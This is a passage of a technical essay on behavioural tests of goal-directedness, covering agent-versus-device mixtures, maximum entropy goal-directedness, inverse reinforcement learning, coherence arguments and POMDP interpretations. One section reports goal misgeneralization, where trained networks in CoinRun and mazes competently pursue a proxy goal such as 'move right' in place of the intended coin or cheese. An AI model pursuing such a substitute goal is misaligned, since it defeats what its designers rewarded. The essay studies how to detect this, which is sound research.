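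so an agent that keeps its goal throughout pays at most another $\ln(T+1)$ nats. A change of goal at step 50 costs roughly $\ln 51 + \ln 4 \approx 5.3$ nats, nearly as much as guessing four moves. Agents can thus change their minds now and then, but a system that seems to change its goal every few steps gains nothing from the agent description. (This prior didn't combine well with the integral over $\epsilon$, so for this run they averaged over 50 evenly spaced values of $\epsilon$ instead.)

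Without the switching prior, the same run takes 92.14 nats to encode under the agent mixture, and the device description is shorter by 27.7 nats. Dropping the assumption that agents can change their goals therefore moves the observer from near-certainty that the system is an agent to near-certainty that it is a device.

The agent models do better on the other runs, and they also have more information. They use the system's position and the entire map, while the devices use only the cell in front and the last move. But knowing the position alone would not help the devices much. Suppose they had a separate table entry for every position. On the first trip along a 20-step route, every entry is new and each move adds $\ln 4$ nats of log loss, which is no better than guessing. After ten identical trips, the total loss is 5.66 nats per entry, or 113 nats for the route. An agent model with the right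 goal would have a total loss of $\ln 201 \approx 5.3$ nats over all ten trips, if there is always one best move. The table's loss is higher because it has to be fitted separately for each cell, whereas the goal determines the right move in every cell at once.

### Why random behaviour comes out as a device

For the random run, the posterior probability of "device" is 0.92, although nothing in the run looks like a rule. This is because the test has only two classes, whose probabilities must add up to 1, and the device mixture predicts the run better than the agent class does. Both predict it worse than uniform guessing, which has a log loss of 138.63 nats over 100 moves.

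The device description fits a random walker less badly because a device can choose evenly among four moves in every context, which an ε-greedy agent can't quite imitate. A random walker misses the best move 3/4 of the time when there is only one, but misses both only half the time when there are two. A single value of $\epsilon$ has to cover both situations, and Orseau and colleagues report a best value of about 0.6. The 0.92 probability of "device" may be too high. The published counts behind the device's figure cover 99 moves, and if the agent's figure covers all 100, then $\ln 4$ of the 2.47-nat difference comes from the extra move. Correcting for this would lower the probability to about 0.75.

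The obvious remedy is to add a third class, "random", that assigns every move a probability of 1/4. If each class had a prior of 1/3, the random run would come out as random with a probability of about 0.95 or more.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, who name the 2018 test as the closest work to their own, use uniform guessing as a baseline. They ask how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal. One of their examples is a mouse that smells cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. It would score 0.69 if it always moved towards the cheese, and a random mouse would score 0. (So would any mouse whose moves make no difference to whether it gets cheese. A mouse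 that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the goal predicts its moves equally well.)

However, MacDermott and colleagues' measure has no class of devices, so a mechanical mouse with the rule "turn towards the smell" also gets the full 0.69. The measure can distinguish goal-directed behaviour from noise but not from rule-following, whereas the 2018 test compares goals with rules but leaves out noise. There seems to be no reason why one test couldn't include goals, rules and noise.

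### Which goals should count?

When the four balloons are the only goals the test considers, "device" means "not heading for one of these balloons". A security guard who walks in circles around a building has a goal, but it isn't on the list, so the test would classify the guard as a device.

Adding more single-square goals penalises the agent explanation only slightly. If all 400 squares of a 20-by-20 grid were possible goals, each would have a weight of 1/400 instead of 1/4, which would add at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats to the penalty. The straight run to the magenta balloon would still come out as an agent, although its lead could shrink from 6.9 nats to about 2.2. But if a goal could be to visit any set of squares, there would be $2^{400}$ goals. Giving them equal weight would impose a penalty of 277 nats, far more than any run in the experiments could offset, so some goals must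 have much more weight than others. Orseau and colleagues suggest a Solomonoff prior for goals as well as devices, which would favour goals with short descriptions, but they didn't test this.

A larger class of goals also contains trivial ones, such as a reward that is the same everywhere, which makes every action a best action. In the 2018 model, an agent chooses evenly among its best actions, so this goal predicts each of the four moves with probability 1/4, the same as uniform guessing. Any run with a clear pattern has a better explanation. A reward that is lower in one square and the same everywhere else isn't much better, since it only predicts that the agent will stay out of that square.

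Trivial goals do cause problems when the behaviour really is random. Suppose constant reward is added as a fifth goal, with no error term because no action can be an error. The agent mixture's log loss on the random run is then at most $138.63 + \ln 5 \approx 140.2$ nats, less than the device mixture's 141.64. The verdict changes to "agent", with a probability of about 0.8, even though the added goal favours no action over any other. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give a similar example against MacDermott and colleagues. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every mouse a score of 0 in that maze, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the maximum, so every mouse is as goal-directed as it could be. The sensible fix for the 2018 test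 is probably to move such goals into the third class.

The other extreme is a goal tailored to the system's behaviour, such as a reward for taking exactly the path that the system took. Such a goal explains any deterministic run with a loss of only $\ln(T+1)$ nats, so only a low prior weight can count against it. Its prior is low because describing the goal takes about as much space as describing the path. The penalty on goals that Orseau and colleagues propose for use with the speed prior would help, but it would also penalise ordinary goals. Doubling the penalty on a goal that takes 20 bits to describe adds 13.9 nats, which is more than the agent's lead in the runs to the magenta and blue balloons.

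McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is the only best one for some goal, and they say their work calls into question whether this approach can, even in principle, tell agents from non-agents. The 2018 test, which Simon McGregor also co-wrote, can still be applied when some goal fits a device. It compares how surprising the run is under each description, with a penalty for complexity, and the result depends on the prior. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that whether thermostats and other simple systems have agency depends on a choice of reference frame. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively at all. In their view, such measures only show how well a formal model fits a system. The 2018 paper makes a similar claim about its own definition when it calls it "relative".

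### Mistakes that follow a pattern

An average chess player who faces a grandmaster is clearly trying to win. The player makes many mistakes, but they tend to be moves that look good and fail for a reason that only becomes apparent several moves later. The ε-greedy model gives such a mistake the same probability as absurdly sacrificing a queen. The model can accommodate many errors, as the 66-step run shows, but it can't predict which errors an agent with that goal would make.

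MacDermott and colleagues partly solve the problem of recognising agents that make mistakes. In their models, an agent is less likely to make a mistake the more it would hinder the agent's goal, and one parameter covers every level of competence from random to perfect. This doesn't help with an agent whose mistakes come from false beliefs.

Suppose a robot walks 20 steps along a corridor towards a balloon, finds that someone has closed the door at the end, and walks 20 steps back to try another way. An observer who knows that the door was closed all along would count the first 20 moves as mistakes. Encoding the run would then take 51 nats under the ε-greedy agent model, but only about 16 under the device mixture, because the rule "keep going, and turn back at obstacles" fits the run well. If the observer judges the moves by what the robot knew at the time, all 40 were the best available,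 and encoding the run takes only $\ln 41 \approx 3.7$ nats under the agent model. So we would classify the robot as a device if we assume that it knew about the door, and as an agent if we assume that it didn't.

Orseau and colleagues have a partial answer. In their general definition, the agent's model of the environment can be wrong, or can be a mixture that the agent updates as it learns. In their experiments, they instead compute the best moves from the true map. To allow for wrong or changing beliefs, an observer would have to infer both beliefs and goals from the same behaviour, and either can often explain a strange move. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by looking inside the system, so that its actions can be judged against its own beliefs as well as the facts.

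### Success by accident

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) interpret the 2018 definition as calling a system an agent if its behaviour can be compressed by stating an objective. They object that if a system has only a few possible behaviours, there is nothing to compress, because a direct description is already as short as it can be.

If a mouse chooses once between left and right, the device mixture gives its choice a probability of 1/2. The agent model for a mouse that wants cheese gives the same probability, since $\int_0^1 (1-\epsilon)\,d\epsilon = 1/2$. The posterior therefore stays at 0.5, which is reasonable because one choice is hardly any evidence. More trials help less than one would hope. Suppose the mouse makes 20 choices, with the cheese ten times on each side, and always goes to the cheese. The agent model gives this a probability of 1/21, while a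 device with one entry for each side gives it $1/11 \times 1/11 = 1/121$. Both models describe the same behaviour, going where the cheese is, and the odds favour "agent" by about 6 to 1 only because the device model has two unknown probabilities and the agent model has one.

The second problem is accidental optimality. Kenton and colleagues imagine a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as anything could, but it isn't trying to. A test based only on what a system actually does may classify the rock as an agent.

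A wind-up toy shows how this could happen on the grid. It keeps moving in whatever direction someone pushes it. Suppose somebody pushes it down a corridor with a balloon at the end, the only balloon on the grid, and it then takes $T$ steps straight to the balloon. The agent model assigns these steps a probability of $1/(T+1)$, and the device mixture assigns them

$$\frac{3! \, T!}{(T+3)!} = \frac{6}{(T+1)(T+2)(T+3)}.$$

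The odds in favour of "agent" are therefore $(T+2)(T+3)/6$ to 1. They are about 84 to 1 in a 20-step corridor and about 1,750 to 1 in a 100-step corridor, even though a longer corridor provides no new information about the toy. Again, the toy does only what its rule predicts, and the device mixture loses because it has more probabilities to learn.

Orseau and colleagues could reply in two ways. First, the tables are not weighted by simplicity, and a prior that favoured short rules would give "keep going" a much larger weight. Second, the observer could watch the toy for longer and in more varied situations. Suppose four 20-step corridors meet in a cross, with the balloon at the end of one, and someone pushes the toy down each corridor once. The negative log probability of the four runs together is about 30 nats under the device mixture and 113 under the agent model, so the accident no longer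 leads the test to the wrong answer. But the observer has to arrange this variety or be lucky enough to see it. Kenton and colleagues instead make the variation part of their definition, by asking whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues used the two mixtures to distinguish two reasons a trained system might do badly in a new environment. It may have become incompetent there, or it may be competently pursuing something other than what its designers rewarded, which they call goal misgeneralization. By their formal definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new environment is low and the agent mixture gives the system's runs a higher probability, on average, than the device mixture does. One can then use Bayes' rule to infer which goals the system is most likely to be pursuing.

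Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it in random places, the trained network mostly ignored it and carried on to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this much less common.

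We could ascribe to this network the goal "move right" or the goal "get to the end wall", since both lead to the same behaviour in an ordinary level. Rajcic and Søgaard consider this ambiguity a general problem, since a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. Langosco and colleagues tested the two goals by letting the character pass through the end wall. The character kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So the critic and the part of the system that chooses the character's moves seem to have learned different substitutes for the coin.

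The CoinRun network could be described as an agent with the goal of going right, or as a device that goes right. According to the appendix, it has no memory and receives no stacked frames, so each action depends only on the current image. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment while presenting their company's own training method. A conventionally trained network got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a policy that chose at random among three rightward moves, without using the screen image, got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the small difference may come only from the network's ability to avoid monsters and lava. Device descriptions are good at capturing short rules such as "Move right, and jump if there is something in the way". Whether the network meets the formal definition depends on how that rule compares with the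 goal, and Langosco and colleagues didn't compute the mixtures for CoinRun.

Their maze experiment is a more convincing case of an agent with the wrong goal. A network trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner went to that corner in new mazes, even when the cheese was somewhere else. The goal "get to the upper right corner" predicts its route well, whereas a rule that depends only on what is directly ahead couldn't reliably find the way through an unfamiliar maze.

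They did compute the mixtures in a 20-by-20 gridworld, but for scripted runs, not trained networks. They fixed a start and a goal, as in training, and then generated four types of run from random starting positions:

- in the "in-distribution" type, the system takes the shortest path to the fixed goal;
- in the "goal misgeneralization" type, the real goal has moved, but the system still takes the shortest path to the old one;
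- in the "capability failure" type, the system moves at random for 50 steps, unless it happens to cross the shortest path from the original start to the goal, which it then follows;
- in the "robust" type, the goal has moved and the system takes the shortest path to its new position.

The possible goals were all accessible squares, plus the real goal, with equal weights and no switching.

| Type of run | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Probability of "agent" |
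|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 20.8 | 5.7 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 30 | 14.1 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 69 | 72 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 30.5 | 10.5 | 0.9999 |

The classification came out as intended, but the test was easy. The three types classified as agents all follow shortest paths, and the fourth is mostly a random walk. Over 50 moves, the device mixture had a log loss of 69 nats, compared with 69.3 for uniform guessing, so it found essentially no rule in this run. As in the 2018 experiment, random behaviour was classified as a device because there was no other category for it.

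A system that competently follows a rule in the new environment but gets a low reward would be harder to classify. An example is a wall-follower that goes around a room without reaching the goal in the middle. The device mixture would fit it better, so by the formal definition this wouldn't be goal misgeneralization. But it would be odd to call it a capability failure, since the system does exactly what it did in training and does it well. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the division into agents and devices is somewhat restrictive, that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to find, and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

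This is probably why later work mentions the mixtures more than it uses them. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites them as the formal account of goal misgeneralization but doesn't compute them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead measures return on a proxy goal, which the policy may have learned by mistake. The paper counts it as goal misgeneralization when a policy does well on the proxy but poorly on the true goal in levels where the two conflict. A good proxy goal is hard to define in one of its tasks, a maze where a mouse collects keys to open chests. There, the paper counts the keys the mouse carries. At most three chests are within reach in the levels that matter, so a mouse with more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents with over 100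 pipelines and tests each agent in over 250 new environments, to see how well one can predict its behaviour from its training.

These measures are much easier to compute, but they don't compare the goal with a rule. A policy that moves right by fixed reflex and one that is trying to reach the right-hand end could have the same return on the proxy.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists conditions under which behaviour could, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The agent must observe everything relevant, maximise its utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments. The observer must be able to design those environments and test the agent in them. In the 2018 experiments, the observer had a complete map and could allow for some random errors, but nobody changed the grid in which it watched each run.

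## Does every mapping pursue some goal?

An observer who may attribute any reward function can find a goal for every device. A constant reward of $c$ per step gives every policy the same value, $c/(1-\gamma)$, so every policy is optimal, including the device's. The observer could also tailor the reward to the device, giving 1 for each step on which it follows its table and 0 for any other action. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a deterministic device collects a discounted total of 10 under this reward, while a policy that departed from the table once, on the fifth step, would collect about 9.34.

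Neither goal is very useful, because the first predicts nothing and only an observer who already has the table can write down the second. It is hard to find a criterion that rules out these goals without also ruling out ordinary ones, such as reaching a balloon.

### Which rewards explain a given policy?

The problem is old in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace it to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell, who observed that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal in a known MDP.

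Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let $V(s)$ be the value of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$. Then $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every state $s$ and every action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s)) \, V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a) \, V(s').$$

In words, no other action leads to better states on average. A constant reward always satisfies these conditions because it makes all states equally good. If a reward $R$ satisfies them, so does $5R$. Martin's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes this example in a list of reasons why the problem has no unique answer.

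But the conditions do exclude some rewards. Suppose a robot in a world of two rooms, A and B, can stay or switch at each step, and it always switches. Suppose also that its reward depends only on which room it is in. Switching is optimal in room A only if $V(B) \ge V(A)$, and in room B only if $V(A) \ge V(B)$. The two values must therefore be equal, which is possible only if the two rooms have the same reward. So only a constant reward explains this robot, and it equally well explains a robot that never moves.

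A reward for switching rooms would fully explain the robot's behaviour, as would a reward for being in a different room from one step ago, if the state included that information. Whether every mapping pursues a non-constant goal therefore depends on what goals can refer to. If they can refer to actions or whole histories, a reward can always be constructed to fit the mapping, but if they can refer only to the present state of a known world, many policies have only a constant goal.

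### Shah's argument about coherence

Tailored goals became important in a debate about advanced AI. Coherence arguments are meant to show that anyone whose choices don't maximise some expected utility could improve on their strategy. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a penny for each swap, and end up with the original drink and three pence less. Some people concluded that a capable AI system, which would presumably avoid such losses, would have to be goal-directed.

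Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objected that any policy whatsoever maximises a utility function over histories and actions:

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy would take action } a \text{ after history } h, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The robot that turns right at walls maximises a reward tailored to that behaviour. Even the person swapping drinks maximises a utility function that ranks the history with all three swaps above any other. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that, whatever an agent is observed to do, it could have a utility function that rates its actual history highest. So if some behaviour isn't goal-directed, maximising some utility function isn't enough to make a system goal-directed.

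In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez considers this argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah's conclusion. By goal-directed she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Her claim seems compatible with Shah's narrower point, because there could be pressure on systems to become goal-directed even if every policy is coherent under some utility function. But inferring goals from coherence requires an assumption about which outcomes a system could plausibly care about, and the coherence arguments don't supply one.

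### A task for which only one policy is best

Shah's construction gives every deterministic policy a goal. McGregor and colleagues prove a sharper result in their own framework. They define a "teleo-environment" as a task together with a criterion of success. At each step it takes in the device's action, returns an observation, and may produce a success signal that the device can't observe. A policy is best if no other is more likely to succeed at least once. They show that a policy is the *only* best one for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic.

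To see why every deterministic policy has such a task, consider a device that goes left on a red light and right on a blue one. At each step, the light is red or blue with equal probability. If the device has followed its rule at every step so far, including the current one, it has a 1/2 chance of succeeding at that step. Once it deviates, it can no longer succeed. A device that always follows the rule has unlimited chances, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. One that first deviates at step $t$ has only $t - 1$ chances, so it succeeds with probability $1 - 2^{-(t-1)}$.

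| First deviation from the rule | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 0.5 |
| Step 5 | 0.9375 |
| Step 11 | 0.9990 |
| Never | 1 |

Occasional errors also reduce the probability of success. A device that breaks the rule with probability $\delta$ at each step succeeds with probability $(1-\delta)/(1+\delta)$, or about 0.82 if it errs 10% of the time. Even a very rare deviation lowers the probability. Suppose a policy follows the rule except that it goes right on the tenth step if all ten lights have been red. It fails only if it sees ten reds and has lost nine coin flips by then, which happens with probability $2^{-19}$, or about 1 in 524,000. This is still more than 0, so the original device is still the only best one.

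(In the paper's own proof, success has a probability of 3/4 and the draw happens at the same time as the action. A device that first deviates at step $t$ therefore gets $t$ draws, and its probability of success is $1 - (1/4)^t$. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would do.)

McGregor and colleagues show that two features of this example are necessary if the device has at least two possible actions. First, it must never be certain that the device has already succeeded, because it could then do anything afterwards without being worse off. Second, every observation must remain possible while the device behaves optimally. If the light could never turn blue, a device that went left on blue would do equally well.

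The other half of the theorem is that a policy that randomises can't be the only best one. Suppose the device goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3 the first time it sees red. We could make that choice for it in advance, by a weighted coin, without changing its behaviour. Its probability of success is therefore

$$S = 0.7 \, S_{\text{left}} + 0.3 \, S_{\text{right}},$$

where $S_{\text{left}}$ and $S_{\text{right}}$ belong to policies that are the same except that this one choice is fixed. An average can't exceed both of the numbers it averages, so at least one of the fixed policies does as well as the original or better. A random policy can still tie for best, for example in a task where success never happens. This is why McGregor and colleagues can say that every system has an interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though possibly a trivial one. (The theorem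 requires unrestricted policies. With limited memory, a random policy can be uniquely best, as in the problem of the absent-minded driver.)

### How much the theorem counts against behavioural tests

McGregor and colleagues describe the result as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem". The only distinctive feature of systems that are optimal for some goal is that they are deterministic, or at least do no better than some deterministic system, so an observer has no other way to recognise them from their behaviour. More data wouldn't help, because the theorist in their framework already knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of observations.

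The theorem applies so widely because the theorist can choose the device's beliefs as well as its goal. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer usually knows the environment and looks only for the reward. A teleo-environment combines an environment with a goal, and it needn't resemble the world the device is actually in. To apply the construction to a thermostat, we would have to say it believes that its goal becomes impossible if it ever leaves the heating off in a cold room. The robot that always switches rooms becomes equally easy to explain if it can believe that treasure will appear somewhere as long as it never stays in the same room.

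McGregor and colleagues concede that explaining a real agent by such a belief would rarely, if ever, be fruitful. Their framework determines which attributions are consistent with a policy, but not which are natural or useful. They say their work lacks a crucial component, Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that bounded rationality, where a policy only has to be the best of those a limited system could carry out, might provide this component.

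They also leave out the form in which an agent holds a belief. Someone can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of that number is 49, although both beliefs describe the same jar. When they attribute a belief to a device, they mean that it behaves consistently with the belief, not that it reasons about it. So the theorem rules out "it is optimal for some goal" as a criterion of agency, but most people who attribute goals mean something more demanding.

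### Goals that are shorter than the mapping

A stricter test is to count a goal only if it gives a shorter description of the behaviour than the mapping does. The tailored reward fails because, to state it for one of the 24-context devices, an observer has to write out the device's table, which takes 48 bits, and then add that following the table earns a reward. The constant reward is short, but it doesn't determine the behaviour, so the observer still needs the table.

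By comparison, a robot on a 20-by-20 grid might take a shortest route to one particular square from wherever it starts. A table with one of four moves for each square takes 800 bits. Naming the target takes about 8.6 bits, since $\log_2 400 \approx 8.6$, but turning the target into moves also requires a map, which might take 400 bits to show which squares are walls, and a program that finds shortest routes. If the observer counts the bits for all of this, the goal might not save much for a single robot. But the same map and program work for every other target on the grid, so each new target takes 9 more bits, while a new table would take another 800.

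This is close to the usual reason for wanting to recover a reward function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes reward functions as a succinct form of an agent's preferences that people can transfer to another agent, even one whose task has some additional states. A table has no entries for those states.

The requirement also excludes most mappings. Suppose the observer has a fixed map and planning program, so each goal determines at most one table. There are $2^{48}$ deterministic tables with 24 contexts, but fewer than $2^{39}$ descriptions of 38 bits or less. So even if every deterministic policy is optimal for some goal, fewer than one table in 512 can have a goal that saves at least 10 bits.

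Comparing description lengths seems to classify familiar cases sensibly. The wall-follower is a device because "turn right at walls" is already a short rule, and a reward for turning right at walls is no shorter. But length depends on the language of the description and on what the observer takes for granted. The robot on the grid is an agent by a wide margin for someone who has the map, and perhaps by a narrow one for someone who doesn't. And unless running time counts too, a device program that contains a planner is nearly as short as the goal.

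### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues leave the length of a goal aside and score how well it predicts the policy, as in their example of the mouse and the cheese. A goal alone doesn't yield a prediction, because a system might pursue it well or badly. They therefore consider every level of expected utility that some policy could attain. For each level, they take the policy that attains it while being as random as possible otherwise (the one with maximum entropy), so as not to assume anything about the system except how successful it is. In an MDP, all these policies have the form

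$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp[\beta \, Q_\beta(s, a)]}{\sum_{a'} \exp[\beta \, Q_\beta(s, a')]},$$

where $Q_\beta(s, a)$ is a measure of the utility to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, adjusted for the randomness of later choices. The number $\beta$ represents competence. At 0 the choice is uniformly random, a large positive value concentrates it on the best action, and a negative value makes the system avoid the goal.

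Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the advantage of the best such prediction over uniform guessing. With $A$ possible actions at each step,

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_t \left( \ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{A} \right) \right].$$

For the mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, let the utility be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A model with competence $\beta$ gives the right direction a probability of $q = e^\beta / (e^\beta + e^{-\beta})$. The average log probability of the mouse's choice is then $0.8 \ln q + 0.2 \ln(1 - q)$, which is highest at $q = 0.8$. This requires $e^{2\beta} = 4$, so $\beta = \ln 2$, and the mouse gets its score of

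$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.19 \text{ nats}.$$

An observer who overestimated the mouse and assumed $q = 0.95$ would have an advantage of only 0.05 nats, because the wrong choices would be much more surprising. The score also falls fairly quickly with errors, so the mouse would have to be right about 89% of the time to get half of the maximum score.

Maximising over $\beta$ also removes the ambiguity between $R$ and $5R$. Doubling the utilities halves the best $\beta$ and leaves the score unchanged. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, a system that always chose correctly would have a log probability of −0.13 under the original utilities and −0.018 under the doubled ones. It would seem more goal-directed only because the units had changed.

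If the observer doesn't know the goal, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of possible utility functions. With no restriction on the class, this becomes trivial too. For a deterministic policy, the tailored reward makes its own actions uniquely best, and a very large $\beta$ then predicts them perfectly. The score is the maximum of $\ln A$ per step, or 1.39 nats for any deterministic device with four moves. A random policy can have a tailored utility as well, namely $U(s, a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s)$. With $\beta = 1$ this gives

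$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp[\ln \pi(a \mid s)]}{\sum_{a'} \exp[\ln \pi(a' \mid s)]} = \pi(a \mid s),$$

which is exactly the right prediction. The score is then $\ln A$ minus the average entropy of the policy's choices, so it measures only how predictable the system is once one knows its policy. A machine that always moves left would be as goal-directed as anything could be.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy has maximal goal-directedness with respect to its own actions. Their remedy is to allow only utility functions of variables other than the actions, such as the states of an MDP. This works for the robot in the two rooms. A utility function of the room favours the same room at every step, but the robot heads for room A half the time and room B the other half. No choice of $\beta$ predicts its actions better than uniform guessing, so the robot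 scores 0, although its behaviour is completely regular.

Restricting the variables doesn't always lead to the right goal. MacDermott and colleagues used a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row and a goal in the top right corner. They extended the goal region from one square to as many as four, and each time measured a policy that was optimal for the new reward. The policy's score with respect to the true reward fell as the region grew, because more policies do well on an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of trying. But when they used a neural network to search for any utility function over positions, the score stayed high. The policy went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares alone, and the search favoured that narrower goal.

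Means can also look like ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions can affect a target only through an intermediate variable, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target, provided the utility function can be any function of the variable in question. For example, an agent that is goal-directed about next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow. They consider this useful because an observer doesn't have to look arbitrarily far ahead to find evidence of a goal. But a high score doesn't show which of the two the agent is ultimately after. This approach relies on the choice of variables for much of what the previous approach got from the length of the description.

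### Interpreting internal states as beliefs

All of these attributions concern only behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also require an interpretation to fit the machine's internal states. The observer proposes a POMDP and a map $\psi$ that assigns to each internal state $m$ a probability distribution over the task's hidden states. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions. First, when an observation takes the machine from $m$ to $m'$, Bayes' rule must yield the belief $\psi(m')$ from $\psi(m)$, the machine's action and the observation. Second, in each state the machine must take the action that an optimal policy $\pi^*$ would choose for the corresponding belief, so its output is $\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m))$.

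Their example uses a task from the 1970s with two hidden states, two actions and two possible observations. The machine's internal state is a number $m$ between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the machine's degree of belief that the hidden state is state 1. It takes action 1 if $m$ is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose that $m = 0.5$, so the machine takes action 2. In the proposed task, this leaves a probability of 0.45 that the next hidden state is state 1. Observation 2 has a probability of 0.1 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, so if the machine receives it, Bayes' rule gives

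$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.1}{0.45 \times 0.1 + 0.55 \times 0.6} = 0.12.$$

The machine's own update formula also takes 0.5 to 0.12. After observation 1, both calculations give 0.648. If observation 2 comes twice in a row, $m$ falls from 0.12 to about 0.105, and the machine changes to action 1. (The payoffs printed with the example fit this policy only if one reads them as costs to keep low, not as rewards.)

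The beliefs have to be consistent but needn't be correct. Biehl and Virgo's definition can count a machine as solving the proposed POMDP even if that POMDP doesn't describe the machine's actual environment. But the machine's internal states limit which beliefs an observer can attribute to it. A machine with two memory states can have at most two different beliefs, so an observer couldn't interpret it as tracking a probability that takes more than two values, however well it behaved on a short run.

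Even so, an observer can still tailor a goal to the machine. For example, the device that goes left on red and right on blue has one memory state for each colour. The observer can define a task whose hidden state is the colour of the latest light, and whose reward is 1 for going left on red or right on blue. If each memory state is interpreted as certainty about the corresponding colour, the device's beliefs update correctly and its actions are optimal. The same construction works for any machine whose memory changes deterministically, if the task's hidden state is a copy of the machine's memory. Looking inside the machine therefore helps an observer reject particular interpretations, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are interesting.

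Requiring the attributed beliefs to stay consistent over time doesn't help either. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is best for some teleo-environment, then what remains of the policy after any step is best for an updated version of that environment. The update is Bayesian, with the added assumption that success hasn't happened yet. Suppose an agent can't tell situation X from situation Y. It ends up in X if it succeeds on the first step, and there only action A would bring a second success. It ends up in Y if it fails, and there only action B would bring a first success. Even if X has a probability of 0.9, the agent should take action B, because its choice matters only in Y. The testing task for the red and blue lights meets the consistency requirement easily, because after each correct step the remaining task is the same as before.

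*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to an older claim from cybernetics, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) contrasts the two versions. In the original 1970 theorem, the regulator has access to the full state of the system, and the simplest of the best regulators must mirror the system's structure. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent that has a memory and senses only part of its environment. They prove that whenever such an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. Brooks's robots got around offices without a detailed internal map, and the theorem doesn't imply otherwise, because the model is part of the observer's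 interpretation. For some successful regulators, that model may be trivial.

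## Does the response change when its consequences change?

So far, the observer has looked for the description that best fits a system in a fixed world, but an experimenter can also change that world. Suppose someone moves the charging point to the other end of the building and updates the floor plan in the robot's memory. A robot that searches the plan at each junction takes a new route, while a robot with a stored table of turns drives to where the charger used to be. The two robots behaved identically before the move, but a single trip afterwards is enough to tell them apart.

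There are two things to change: what an action leads to, and what the result is worth. A device's table $\pi(y \mid c)$ gives the probability of action $y$ in context $c$. It contains no term for either of these, so it stays the same when they change. An agent that chooses by predicted outcomes has a policy that depends on both:

$$Q(c, y) = \sum_o P(o \mid c, y) \, u(o), \qquad \pi(y \mid c) = \frac{\exp[\beta \, Q(c, y)]}{\sum_{y'} \exp[\beta \, Q(c, y')]}.$$

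Here $P(o \mid c, y)$ is the agent's estimate of how likely $y$ is to produce outcome $o$, $u(o)$ is that outcome's current value to the agent, and $\beta$ is the agent's competence.

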